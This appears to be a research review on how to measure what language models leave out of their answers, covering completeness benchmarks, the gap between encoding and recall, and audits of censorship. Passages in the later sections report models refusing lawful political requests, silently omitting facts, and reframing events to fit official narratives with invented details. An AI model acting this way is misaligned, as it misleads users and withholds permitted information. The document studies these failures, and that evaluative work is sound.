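An answer that meets six checks and misses four scores 6/10, or 0.60. If it contradicts one of those four instead of leaving it out, it scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 3 + 2) = 4/11, or about 0.36. If it states that fact correctly, it scores 7/10, or 0.70. With six checks met, adding a seventh fact therefore raises the expected score only if it has more than about a 70% chance of being right. The formula penalizes omissions without encouraging wild guesses. The final score is a weighted average of the three tiers, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so an answer with all the critical facts and nothing else scores 0.60.

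In August 2026, the best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. It scored 73.7% on a version of the test that named the object in the question, so part of the difficulty was recognizing the object. Omissions were much more common than errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 29% of the checks and contradicted 4%, while the weakest model, Llama 3.2 11B, missed 68% and contradicted 8%.

GAMUT's structure can still let a one-sided answer pass. If the ten drug trials were a flexible list in a rubric, with a minimum of two, an answer could pass by naming two successes. To prevent this, the rubric would need a strict list or a meta-insight such as "most of the trials failed". Only 13% of GAMUT's questions have a meta-insight.

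### Scoring each side separately

A single score can't distinguish selective omission from random omission, as the misleading and balanced answers about the drug showed. A simple remedy is to divide the reference set into sides and score each side separately, as illustrated here with the same two answers.

| Answer | Favorable trials covered | Unfavorable trials covered | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
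| Four favorable, one unfavorable | 4/4 (100%) | 1/6 (17%) | 50% |
| Two favorable, three unfavorable | 2/4 (50%) | 3/6 (50%) | 50% |

Choosing five trials at random would cover 50% of each side on average. The two percentages are s1 and s0 from the selection formula, calculated for the answer instead of the corpus.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, use a similar comparison to test whether summaries of reviews, tweets and news articles represent different opinions fairly. Their measure, Equal Coverage, is

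EC = (1/K) · Σ |p − p_k|,

where K is the number of groups of documents, p_k is the probability that a random sentence of the summary covers a random document from group k, and p is the same probability for all the documents together. Zero means that every group had the same chance. If each trial report is a document and each of the five sentences in an answer covers one report, then p is 5/50, or 0.10. For the misleading answer, p_k is 4/20 = 0.20 for favorable reports and 1/30 = 0.033 for unfavorable ones, so EC is about 0.083. For the balanced answer it is exactly 0. Equal Coverage doesn't require equal space for both sides, since the balanced answer describes more failures than successes.

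Li and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, and compared them with summaries made of randomly chosen sentences from the sources. On news articles for or against a claim, the random summaries had an average EC of 0.018, while the models ranged from 0.112 to 0.142. The differences on the other four datasets were smaller, but no model was more balanced than random choice on any of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because a sentence they write often covers several documents, while a copied sentence may cover only the document it came from, and this alone can make EC larger.

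One lopsided answer can also be an accident, with a probability of about 2.4% in the drug example. The probability of the same accident for three drugs with the same trial record is about one in 74,000. Li and colleagues therefore use a second measure, Coverage Parity, which averages each group's over- or under-representation across many summaries, so that accidental leanings cancel out and only consistent ones remain. Coverage Parity has to be used with Equal Coverage, because a system that strongly favors one side in half its summaries and the other side in the rest would have good parity even though every summary misled its readers. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) uses both measures.

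Side-by-side scoring only reveals an imbalance between categories that someone has labeled. For example, if trials are labeled only by result, the scoring would not show that an answer had left out every trial in elderly patients.

### Who writes the reference set

All of these scores depend on the reference set, and language models increasingly write it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models are much better at judging whether an item belongs on a list than at writing the whole list. One task was to pick out the words in a short list that fit a rule, such as containing a double letter. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1 had an F1 score of 0.93 when it judged words one at a time and 0.67 when it had to list them all. With reasoning on, it scored 0.98 on both. Reasoning may not help with a question such as what is known about a drug, because no simple rule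 generates the answer. On another task, writing tests for computer programs, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 but not GPT-5.1.

In 43,227 scored items from a system in commercial use, omissions outnumbered other errors in the model-written answer keys by about ten to one. Reviewers have trouble finding omissions because there is no entry to question, so they have to repeat the original research. When models reviewed lists with deliberately planted errors, they caught added entries six to seven times as often as missing ones.

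GAMUT's rubrics came from a similar process. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the web, drafted the rubrics, and checked them with a second search. Chen and colleagues then had a small in-house team revise them, because a general pool of annotators couldn't improve on the drafts. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the answers, and its own ranked first. Grading by Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same ranking, which is good evidence that Gemini didn't favor its own answers as a grader. But both graders used the same rubrics, so their agreement doesn't show whether the rubrics overrepresent facts that Gemini tends to find or mention. Having another model draft a sample of the rubrics would test this.

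Experts also leave things out. Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one significant discrepancy in every note. The notes came from two collections, and in the larger one, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies. Some of those omissions were surely reasonable, because a good clinical note is short. But a grader who treated the notes as complete would not notice when a model left out the same facts.

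Search results can also yield few reference facts. *Beyond Precision* extracted an average of only 7 to 11 facts per question from the pages it retrieved, and found that the sources supported just 6–14% of the claims in the models' biographies. Min and colleagues found 58% for ChatGPT, so the lower figures probably reflect how little text the search returned more than how often the models were wrong.

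The most serious problem is a reference set with the same gap as the model. If both contain only the five surviving trial reports, the misleading answer scores 5/5 for completeness. Scoring each side separately doesn't help, because the answer covers all four favorable reports and the only unfavorable one in the set. More careful grading can't fix this either. The reference set has to come from a source that the same selection didn't affect, such as a trial register or, for a censored topic, a model trained without the censorship.

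### Longer answers score higher

Adding text to an answer can raise S but never lower it. *Beyond Precision* tested models on questions that call for long answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every reference fact and covered 44% of the facts, and the sources supported 29% of its claims. GPT-4o-mini made about five claims per fact and covered 43%, and the sources supported 39% of its claims. Gemini's extra length added very little coverage, but a ranking by completeness alone would still put it first.

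GAMUT's penalty discourages padding an answer with false claims but not with true ones. Publishing each answer's length beside its score would help, as would giving every model the same word limit. Side-by-side scores are harder to inflate, because once an answer has described all four successes, the model can narrow the gap between 100% and 17% only by reporting failures, not by adding detail about the successes.

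### Graders that overlook absences

A grader can list a missing fact only if it notices that the fact is missing. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of this ability in *AbsenceBench*. They deleted about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, gave a model both the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were gone. A short program could do this perfectly. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 score of 71%. Most open-weight models scored around 40% or less.

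The same models found additions easily. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. The researchers suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of its input, because a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. Putting a visible marker at each gap raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 67% to 83%, which supports this explanation. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so when grading, a single crucial omission from an otherwise thorough answer may be the hardest kind to catch.

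Models from 2025 still top the ranking on AbsenceBench's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, so it gives no evidence about the models of late 2026. But Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in August 2026, in a more realistic test. They took accurate medical notes and removed, added or altered a fact. A grading model from the GPT family then scored the flawed and intact versions separately. Across eight set-ups, it gave the flawed note a lower score 79–94% of the time when content was added or altered, but only 50–63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. A model from the Gemini family showed the same pattern.

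Rewording the instructions and asking several times made little difference. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped more. The best ordinary set-up flagged 8% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the intact notes. A single prompt that asked for the list and the checks flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the intact ones. This is a large improvement, but the prompt still missed almost two thirds of the notes with omissions.

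These results favor methods that check a list, such as GAMUT and LongRecall, over asking a model whether anything is missing. The direct method of Dejl and colleagues falls in between, because it uses one prompt but asks the model to list both the covered facts and the missing ones. This may be why it did so well on short texts.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests for omissions by editing the source document instead of asking a model for a verdict. It changes one fact, for example from "nearly three quarters" of schools to "nearly two thirds", and measures how far this lowers the probability a model assigns to an existing summary. The probability should drop sharply if the summary states the fact, and less if it leaves the fact out. In a test on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, this method ranked the summary with the omission correctly 76–83% of the time, compared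 with 64% for the best method that used only the text. But rewording the fact without changing its meaning also lowered the probability. Subtracting that effect reduced the figure to 59–62%, which means that much of the signal came from the wording. The method also needs a source document to edit, so it can't check an answer that a model gives from its parametric knowledge.

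## Testing whether a missing fact is unlearned or only unrecalled

A completeness score shows that a fact is missing from an answer, but not why. Suppose a model leaves out the drug's six failed trials. More data would help if the model never learned about them, but may be wasted if it has already encoded them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* recommends larger models or broader data for facts that a model hasn't encoded. For facts it has encoded but can't recall, post-training or time to reason before answering may help. Developers can also train a model to hide a fact, and the model may then fail a recall test even though it could easily have stated the fact.

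### Testing encoding and recall separately

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* uses a benchmark called WikiProfile, which has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact connects two things, such as Oasis and the Boardwalk, the club where the band played its first gig.

| Questions per fact | What the model sees | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The article's text up to just before the answer, to be continued or followed by a question | The fact is encoded |
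| 4 | A question alone, in two wordings and two directions | The model can produce the fact |
| 4 | The same four questions with four options each | The model can recognize the fact |

The encoding questions imitate the context in which the model was first trained on the fact. Each provides about 100 words of the original article, which should lead the model to produce the next words if they are stored at all. The recall questions omit this context and test the fact in both directions, for example with "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"

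Each model answers every question eight times and passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two encoding questions, and as known if it passes all four recall questions. Thinking is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. The researchers turned thinking off for the encoding questions, because a model might otherwise work out a fact it had never stored. They ran the recall questions both with and without thinking.

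GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but, without thinking, failed to recall 26–34% of them. With thinking, they failed to recall 11–12%. Model size mattered more for encoding than for recall. The smallest of Google's open Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion parameters, failed to encode 85% of the facts, while the largest, with 27 billion, failed to encode 23%. As encoding improved, recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

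Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Of these encoded facts, it recalled 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. In models designed for thinking, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and no more than about 20% of those that weren't encoded. This suggests that thinking helps a model find stored facts much more than it helps replace missing ones.

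Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the scoring rule, which counts a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions, but as recalled only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing any question, independently of the others, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts and recall 0.9⁴ = 66% under this rule. Real results aren't independent, so the effect is probably smaller, but the exact size of the gap is still not very informative. It is safer to compare results scored by the same rule, such as GPT-5's pass rates on direct questions (83% of the facts it had encoded) and reverse questions (74%).

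Rewording a question made no detectable difference in any of 104 statistical tests. An investigator who suspects a recall failure should therefore do more than paraphrase, and instead ask the question in reverse, supply some of the surrounding text, or let the model think before answering.

### What a failed encoding test means

Like the FACTS test of parametric knowledge, WikiProfile uses facts from Wikipedia, which are among the least likely to be missing from a corpus. We can therefore infer very little from a 98% encoding rate on Wikipedia about facts that a censor, a filter or a publisher's opt-out kept out of the training data.

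An investigator could write the same ten questions about a document that may have been removed. A full WikiProfile run on a leading model costs around $500, so testing one suspect topic should be affordable. A pass is good evidence that the model encodes the fact, but a failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't. A model that never saw the document won't recognize its opening words, yet may still have learned the fact from another page.

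A model can also miss a fact because of limited capacity. The smallest Gemma model almost certainly trained on much of Wikipedia and still missed most of the facts. Control facts that are equally obscure, but that nobody had a reason to remove, can help distinguish limited capacity from missing data. If a model encodes 90% of other drugs' trial results but only 30% of this drug's failed trials, missing data is a better explanation.

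When a test covers obscure facts, the answer key may also be wrong, so a model's answer may be marked wrong even though it is more accurate than the key. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes an audit of 557 questions about little-known facts from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database of structured facts. Some answers were out of date, such as a headquarters that Roku had left in 2019. Some questions had no clear subject ("In what year was Putnam founded?"). Other answers reflected only one side of a territorial dispute, such as the status of a cape in Crimea.

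### Recognizing a fact without producing it

WikiProfile's reverse questions were harder than its direct ones for nearly every model when the model had to produce the answer. They were no harder when the model chose from four options, and they were easier for nine of the 13 models. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap, because models often judge a proposed answer more reliably than they can supply one.

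*The Future of Facts* tracked the gap between recognizing a fact and recalling it during training. The researchers taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after each pass through the text. The models could tell true statements of these facts from false ones before they could produce the facts themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and leveled off higher. A few mentions of a fact may therefore be enough for recognition but not for recall. If so, removing most of a fact's mentions from the training data could leave a model that agrees with the fact when a user states it but never brings it up.

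The gap also appears in large commercial models. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right final score half the time. When given a proposed score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time.

This limits what a multiple-choice probe can show. A pass means that the model can recognize the fact, which is useful evidence against its being unlearned, but a user who doesn't already know the fact has no options to show the model. Guessing also inflates the score. If a model recognizes a share r of the facts and guesses among four options on the rest, its score is

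a = r + (1 − r)/4, so r = (4a − 1)/3.

A score of 70% then means that the model recognizes about 60% of the facts. The correction assumes that the wrong options are equally tempting, but whether they are depends on who wrote them. *The Future of Facts* points out that a model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France far more easily than "London". The choice between hard and random wrong answers also affects the fill-in-the-blank tests that researchers run on models trained with and without chosen facts.

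A model that agrees with everything will pass a yes-or-no probe made up only of true statements, so the tester has to include false ones and average the scores on the two kinds. Even then, a model may accept two incompatible claims. When the researchers retrained their models on a changed answer, the models produced the new answer but still confirmed the old one. A model might likewise agree both that trial 7 failed and that it succeeded. Anyone testing for a missing fact should therefore also test the claim that would take its place.

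The evidence on thinking is less consistent than WikiProfile suggests. In *The Future of Facts*, raising reasoning effort made no meaningful difference to how often models produced the right answer. That study compared lower with higher effort, while WikiProfile compared thinking with no thinking, so most of the benefit may come from the first few steps. Sports scores and lottery numbers also give models little to reason from.

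Used together, these tests can narrow down why a fact is missing from an answer.

| Continues the original passage | Picks the fact from plausible options | Answers a direct question | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No better than chance | No | Unlearned, or learned too weakly to detect |
| Yes | Yes | No | Unrecalled |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Withheld, or crowded out by other facts |

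### When a model remembers one account and not the other

WikiProfile includes only questions with a single answer, but what a model omits is often a second account that would complicate the first. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with ElephantBench, a benchmark of 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. One question is about Mother Teresa's date of birth, which some pages give as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27, the date of her baptism.

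Pan and colleagues drew their questions from text that developers normally discard, the pages of a web corpus that a standard quality filter rejected. A language model searched these pages for pairs that gave incompatible values for the same detail. GPT-5.6 Sol turned 4,127 of these conflicts into 8,254 questions, half of which name the subject and half of which only describe it. The researchers kept a question if the original pages supported both values, a web search found independent support for each, and human reviewers approved the question.

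The models had no documents or search tools. Their instructions told them to give every value they remembered if reputable sources differed, so a one-sided answer is hard to put down to brevity. A response counted as complete if it gave every reference account, partial if it gave only some, and failed if it gave none or added a wrong answer. If C, P and F are the shares of complete, partial and failed responses, then conditional completeness is

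K = C / (C + P).

K measures how often a model gives the full picture when it gives a correct account at all.

| Model | Complete (C) | Partial (P) | Failed (F) | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% | 51.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0% | 64.1% | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 53.0% | 24.5% | 29.8% |
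| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% | 8.8% |

Kimi K3 was the best of the 32 models in August 2026. Its answers almost always included something correct, but they gave both accounts only about half the time. The K values of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro differ by 20 points, but a test that accepted either answer would have rated the two models about equal, because DeepSeek V4 Pro failed on only slightly more questions.

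Larger models failed less often, but much of the improvement consisted of one-sided answers. From the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to the 397-billion-parameter one, failures fell from 81% to 9% and partial answers rose from 17% to 59%.

ElephantBench doesn't include an encoding test, so a partial answer could mean that the model never learned the second account or that it can't recall it. The results with reasoning suggest that recall is at least part of the problem. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete answers by 14 percentage points, and the model had no search tool, so it had almost certainly learned the extra accounts in training. Reasoning can also make an answer less complete. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B gave both reported dates for Marilyn Monroe's death, August 4 and 5, 1962, but with reasoning it gave only August 5 and added that "no reputable sources report a conflicting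 calendar date". For 206 questions, none of the 32 models gave both accounts. Those questions would be a good place to start looking for gaps that many training corpora share.

### How often each account appears

Pan and colleagues also tested whether the balance between accounts in the corpus predicts how the answers are balanced. For each question, they counted the documents in an open web corpus that supported each account, excluding the pages used to write the question. They then estimated how many percentage points the results changed when the logarithm of one count rose by one standard deviation and the other count stayed the same.

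| More documents for | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more common account | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| The less common account | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

Documents supporting the common account were correlated with the model recalling at least one account. Documents supporting the rarer account were correlated with it recalling both, and had almost no correlation with it recalling neither. If the relationship is causal, deleting pages that support the rarer account would make the model give one account instead of both, without making it fail to recall either more often. A test that accepts one account as a correct answer would miss this change.

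The analysis is correlational, as Pan and colleagues say. Most developers don't disclose their corpora, so the document counts come from a substitute corpus that may differ from the models' training data. Other causes could also produce the same pattern. A famous dispute attracts more pages on both sides, but also pages that describe the dispute itself, and a model may learn from those instead. Historians often present the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic as a range, for example, and 30 of the 32 models gave both reference figures for it. An account may also be rare because it is wrong, and a model may leave it out for that reason. Separating these explanations would require training models on different numbers of documents.

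### Do conflicting dates stand in for suppressed facts?

Most of the sample questions published with *Blind Men and the Elephant* concern dates, ages, prison terms and death tolls, and leaving out the second account often misleads nobody. Sometimes the omission improves the answer. At least three questions list Kenya or Mombasa as a reference answer for Barack Obama's birthplace, so a model that correctly gives just Hawaii or the United States gets only partial credit. The questions also overlap, since all 1,094 come from 402 underlying conflicts, and at least ten ask for the death toll of the 1918 pandemic.

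Pan and colleagues kept a question in ElephantBench only if a web search found independent, authoritative support for both accounts. This excluded facts that survived only on the rejected pages and facts that a government had removed from the public web. ElephantBench therefore tests facts that are rare but available. It shows that models lose the less common account even when nobody has tried to remove it, and deliberate removal would probably do at least as much damage.

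A few questions come closer to suppression. One asks what cause of death Pakistani officials first announced for former prime minister Benazir Bhutto. The reference answers are a skull fracture and a gunshot wound, and none of the 32 models gave both. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, where the answer can depend on whose authority a person recognizes. None of the four models they tested reliably acknowledged the disputes, and reasoning hurt more than it helped. Reasoning did help the larger models on ElephantBench, perhaps because the models differed or the prompts asked for different things.

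A better stand-in is the dataset in *Preserving Historical Truth*, which covers 500 contested events from 45 countries. Each event has a factual account and a revisionist one, which may distort the record by leaving out established facts. The study prompted models about each event in 11 ways, and the share of revisionist answers varied with the model, the country and the type of prompt. A model that gives the factual account of an event in reply to one prompt and the revisionist account in reply to another has learned the facts, so more data is unlikely to be the main remedy.

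### Asking a model for everything it knows

All of these tests start from a fact that somebody chose to ask about. An alternative is to ask the model to list everything it can about a named subject. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) does this with a benchmark called BeQu, which covers 10,000 subjects with Wikipedia articles, including people, places and organizations. The model replies with a list of short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Oasis, first gig, Boardwalk". A grading model compares the list with about 110 statements per subject, taken from Wikipedia and up to 20 web pages.

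Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models on 500 of the subjects in September and October 2026. Omissions were a bigger limitation than errors. GPT-5 Nano had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its completeness was only 8.9%. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest completeness, 34.9%, with a precision of 64%.

A model with low completeness may still have learned the facts it omits. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 subjects. At high effort it did so for only 15, and its completeness rose from 17% to 31%, so it had evidently encoded many facts that it didn't state at low effort. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, at least twice as many empty lists as for any other kind of subject. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that the model was deliberately abstaining, possibly as a side effect of safety training. After an open request,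 an investigator should ask directly about the missing facts before concluding that the model never learned them.

The reference set has gaps too. When Giordano and Razniewski checked a sample of subjects, they found that 20 web pages held only 55% of the information in 50 pages and 41% of the information in 200. The models would probably have looked even less complete against the larger collections. But a reader doesn't need all 110 statements about a minor railway station, so a completeness of 35% isn't in itself a sign of distortion.

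Open requests can bring out facts that no test designer would have thought of, but someone has to check them. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMPEDIA*, had three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from parametric knowledge and compared a sample of the claims with Wikipedia and other web sources. The sources supported 68.4% of the claims and were insufficient to judge 30.5%. Those undecided claims may include true facts that the sources lack, which a search for omissions is meant to find, but they may equally be inventions. When Giordano and Razniewski asked about 100 subjects that don't exist, GPT-5.4 supplied "facts" for 22 of them and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

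### Estimating what a model has yet to say

A single list understates what a model can produce, because another attempt may bring out different facts. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies a method ecologists use, the Good–Turing estimate, to language models. Its procedure, KnowSum, gives a model the same request many times, discards wrong answers, groups different names for the same item, and counts how often each item appears.

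Suppose a model gives one fact about the drug in each of 200 draws, and 50 facts appear exactly once. To estimate the chance that the next draw will produce a new fact, take each of the 200 draws in turn and ask whether it would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199. It would have been new only if its fact appears nowhere else, which is true of exactly 50 draws. The estimate is therefore

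P(new) ≈ n₁/n = 50/200 = 25%,

where n is the number of draws and n₁ the number of facts seen once. If every fact had already appeared several times, n₁ would be zero, and another draw would probably repeat something familiar.

KnowSum looks further ahead. For t·n additional draws, the basic estimate of the number of new facts is

U(t) = n₁t − n₂t² + n₃t³ − …,

where n₂ is the number of facts seen twice, n₃ the number seen three times, and so on. For one more draw, t is 1/200, the later terms are negligible, and U is again 0.25. For another 200 draws, t is 1. If 20 facts had appeared twice and 10 three times, the first three terms would give 50 − 20 + 10 = 40 new facts. When t is greater than 1, the powers grow quickly and the total swings between large positive and negative values, so KnowSum shrinks the later terms to steady it.

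These estimates can change which model appears to know more. GPT-3.5 named 868 mathematical theorems and GPT-4o only 702, but the estimated totals were 1,064 for GPT-3.5 and 1,189 for GPT-4o. Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of their data and accurately predicting how many new theorems it contained. In those tests, they extrapolated by at most three times the amount of data already seen. The published totals deserve less confidence because they extrapolate by a hundred times the amount of data seen.

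The estimate covers what the model would still say if someone kept making the same request, not what was removed from the training data, because a fact the model never produces doesn't affect the counts. Suppose one model learned about all ten drug trials and another learned only about the five surviving reports. If each is asked 200 times to name a trial, the first might name each of its ten about 20 times, and the second might name each of its five about 40 times. In both cases n₁ is zero, so the estimate is that the model has no more trials to name.

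Unrecalled facts can be missed in the same way, because a fact that the model produces only when it sees the original passage may almost never appear in reply to a general request. The totals also changed with the wording of the prompt and with the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses words other than the most likely ones, although neither changes the model's weights.

One of KnowSum's results shows how far the estimated number of facts a model knows can fall below the number that exist. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B for human diseases, it named 763. They estimated that it knew 763 in total, which would mean it had none left to add. The medical database they used to check its answers lists 11,872.

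## Finding facts that a model knows but leaves out

A model that knows about a drug's six failed trials but leaves them out gets the same completeness score as one that never learned about them. To show that a model knows a fact it left out, an investigator has to find a condition in which the model states it.

### Why omissions are harder to see than refusals

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, call an open refusal "hard censorship" and a silent omission "soft censorship". They use "censorship" loosely, because outsiders usually can't tell whether an omission is deliberate. Some refusals are error messages or canned replies that appear word for word in many conversations, which Noels and colleagues attribute to filters outside the model. They attribute refusals that the model composes itself to its training.

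Software can count refusals by searching for stock phrases, but silent omissions contain no such phrases. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) studied only hard censorship because selective framing doesn't register as a refusal. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a phrase search caught 73% of explicit refusals but less than 5% of the answers that recast an event to fit a government's official account.

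Finding a silent omission therefore requires a comparison. Each kind holds something fixed and leaves other explanations open.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Two models | The question | Training text, model size, answer length, general caution |
| One model, asked about two countries | The model and the request | How much the model knows about each country |
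| One model, asked in two languages | The model and the meaning of the question | The training text in each language, answer length |
| One model, asked by two users | The model and the question | Sensible tailoring, chance variation between answers |
| One model's reasoning and its final answer | The model, the question and the attempt | Ordinary summarizing, dropping an idea that was wrong |

### Comparing models on political figures

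Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to "tell me about" 2,371 political figures, using whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. The models came from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel, and included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and others of that generation. About 3% of the 156,486 responses were refusals.

Noels and colleagues scored silent omissions by having another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, check each description against three lists of norms: the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and crimes such as genocide that international conventions prohibit. For each norm, Gemini recorded whether the description said the person had advanced it, harmed it, both or neither. Noels and colleagues expected every model to mention a contribution or harm if at least 80% of the models with a valid description reported it, and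 they counted its absence as soft censorship. For example, GPT-4o left out at least one expected accusation of a crime for 9% of the 310 accused figures from one group of developed countries.

Several models refused prompts about figures from their provider's own country more often. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when the person was born in Russia, and also when the prompt was in Russian. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused prompts about Chinese figures more often than prompts about others. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when the person was from the United States or another developed country. Many other models showed no such pattern.

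The evidence on silent omissions is much weaker, and Noels and colleagues say it is "not clear cut". Wenxiaoyan, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but had a high rate of omissions about them. However, only nine of the 57 figures born in China had an expected accusation, so each figure changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. The scoring also didn't adjust for answer length. Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude had high omission rates and gave shorter answers than average, so some of their omissions may be due to brevity.

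### Which of two models is leaving something out?

A difference between two models' outputs doesn't show which model is at fault. If one model's output includes an accusation that a general committed war crimes and another's doesn't, the second model may have learned of the accusation but left it out, or may never have learned of it. The first model may also have hallucinated it.

Treating the majority view as the reference doesn't solve this problem, because the majority has gaps too. The method can miss an omission because several models share it. Suppose all 14 models describe a Chinese official, and the three Chinese models leave out an accusation that the other 11 include. Only 79% of the models mention the accusation, which is below the 80% cutoff, so it isn't an expected fact and the scoring finds no omission. If only two models leave it out, 86% mention it, and those two count as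 censoring. Most of the panel was also Western, which Noels and colleagues warn may exaggerate the omission rates of non-Western models.

Comparisons between groups of models can also depend heavily on which models each group includes. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared four Chinese and four American models on political requests and on non-political requests of similar harmfulness. The gap in refusals between the two groups was 18 percentage points wider for political requests. But of all the ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, 24% gave a difference at least that large. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the difference disappeared.

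An independent record, such as the FDA's list of trials, can show which model's account is incomplete, but not whether that model knows the missing fact. To find that out, an investigator has to compare the account with other evidence from the same model.

### Changing the country or the language

Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests about lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organizing a petition. The requests came in sets of three that were identical except for the city names and the word for the government. One version was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in a fictional place.

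| Share of requests refused, in English | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| Four American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain these differences, because each model received the same requests in all three settings. The Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan when asked for help with a petition in Canada, but referred the user to official channels for the same petition in China. The American models also refused more often when the setting was China, perhaps because organizing there is riskier for the user, so the pattern alone isn't enough to show that Chinese censorship influenced a model's answers.

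The Chinese models also declined differently when the requests were in Chinese. They deflected 23% of the political requests, compared with 2% in English, by recommending official channels or giving heavily qualified help without openly refusing. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed these responses. Liu and colleagues tested requests for help rather than for facts, but any audit of omissions has the same problem if a model tends to refuse in one language and evade in another, because counting only refusals makes the evasive answers look complete.

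Yang and colleagues gave 21,708 prompts about politically sensitive subjects, in Chinese and English, to nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese. Most prompts asked for a description of a picture. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether each response advanced the Chinese government's official narrative, for example by describing the column of tanks in the 1989 "Tank Man" photograph as a military parade. It flagged 16% of responses to Chinese prompts and 6% of responses to English ones. The models refused slightly less often in Chinese.

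A model uses the same weights in both languages, so it has probably learned any established fact that appears in its English answers but not its Chinese ones. It is less clear why the answers differ. The model may have learned its Chinese from text that includes more state media, or later training may have made its Chinese answers more cautious. Official framing also rose in the two non-Chinese models, Mistral's Pixtral and Meta's Llama 3.2, from 1.6% in English to 6.4% in Chinese. Noels and colleagues cite earlier work in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when the prompt was in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan. Both results suggest that training text is at least part of the cause.

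Newer models may conceal more. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, official framing rose from 4.8% to 33.0% of responses, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. The models also differed in size and design, and four generations are too few to establish a trend. But a developer who tracked only refusals would have concluded that the models were becoming more open.

Yang and colleagues also listed the facts that a faithful response about each subject should contain. About 85% of all responses failed this check, mostly through harmless omission, so a missing fact alone was not a sign of political influence. Among responses with official framing, 57% of failures involved invented or relabeled facts, compared with 13% among other responses. Much of the reframing was therefore false, not just incomplete, and a claim-by-claim check could catch some of it.

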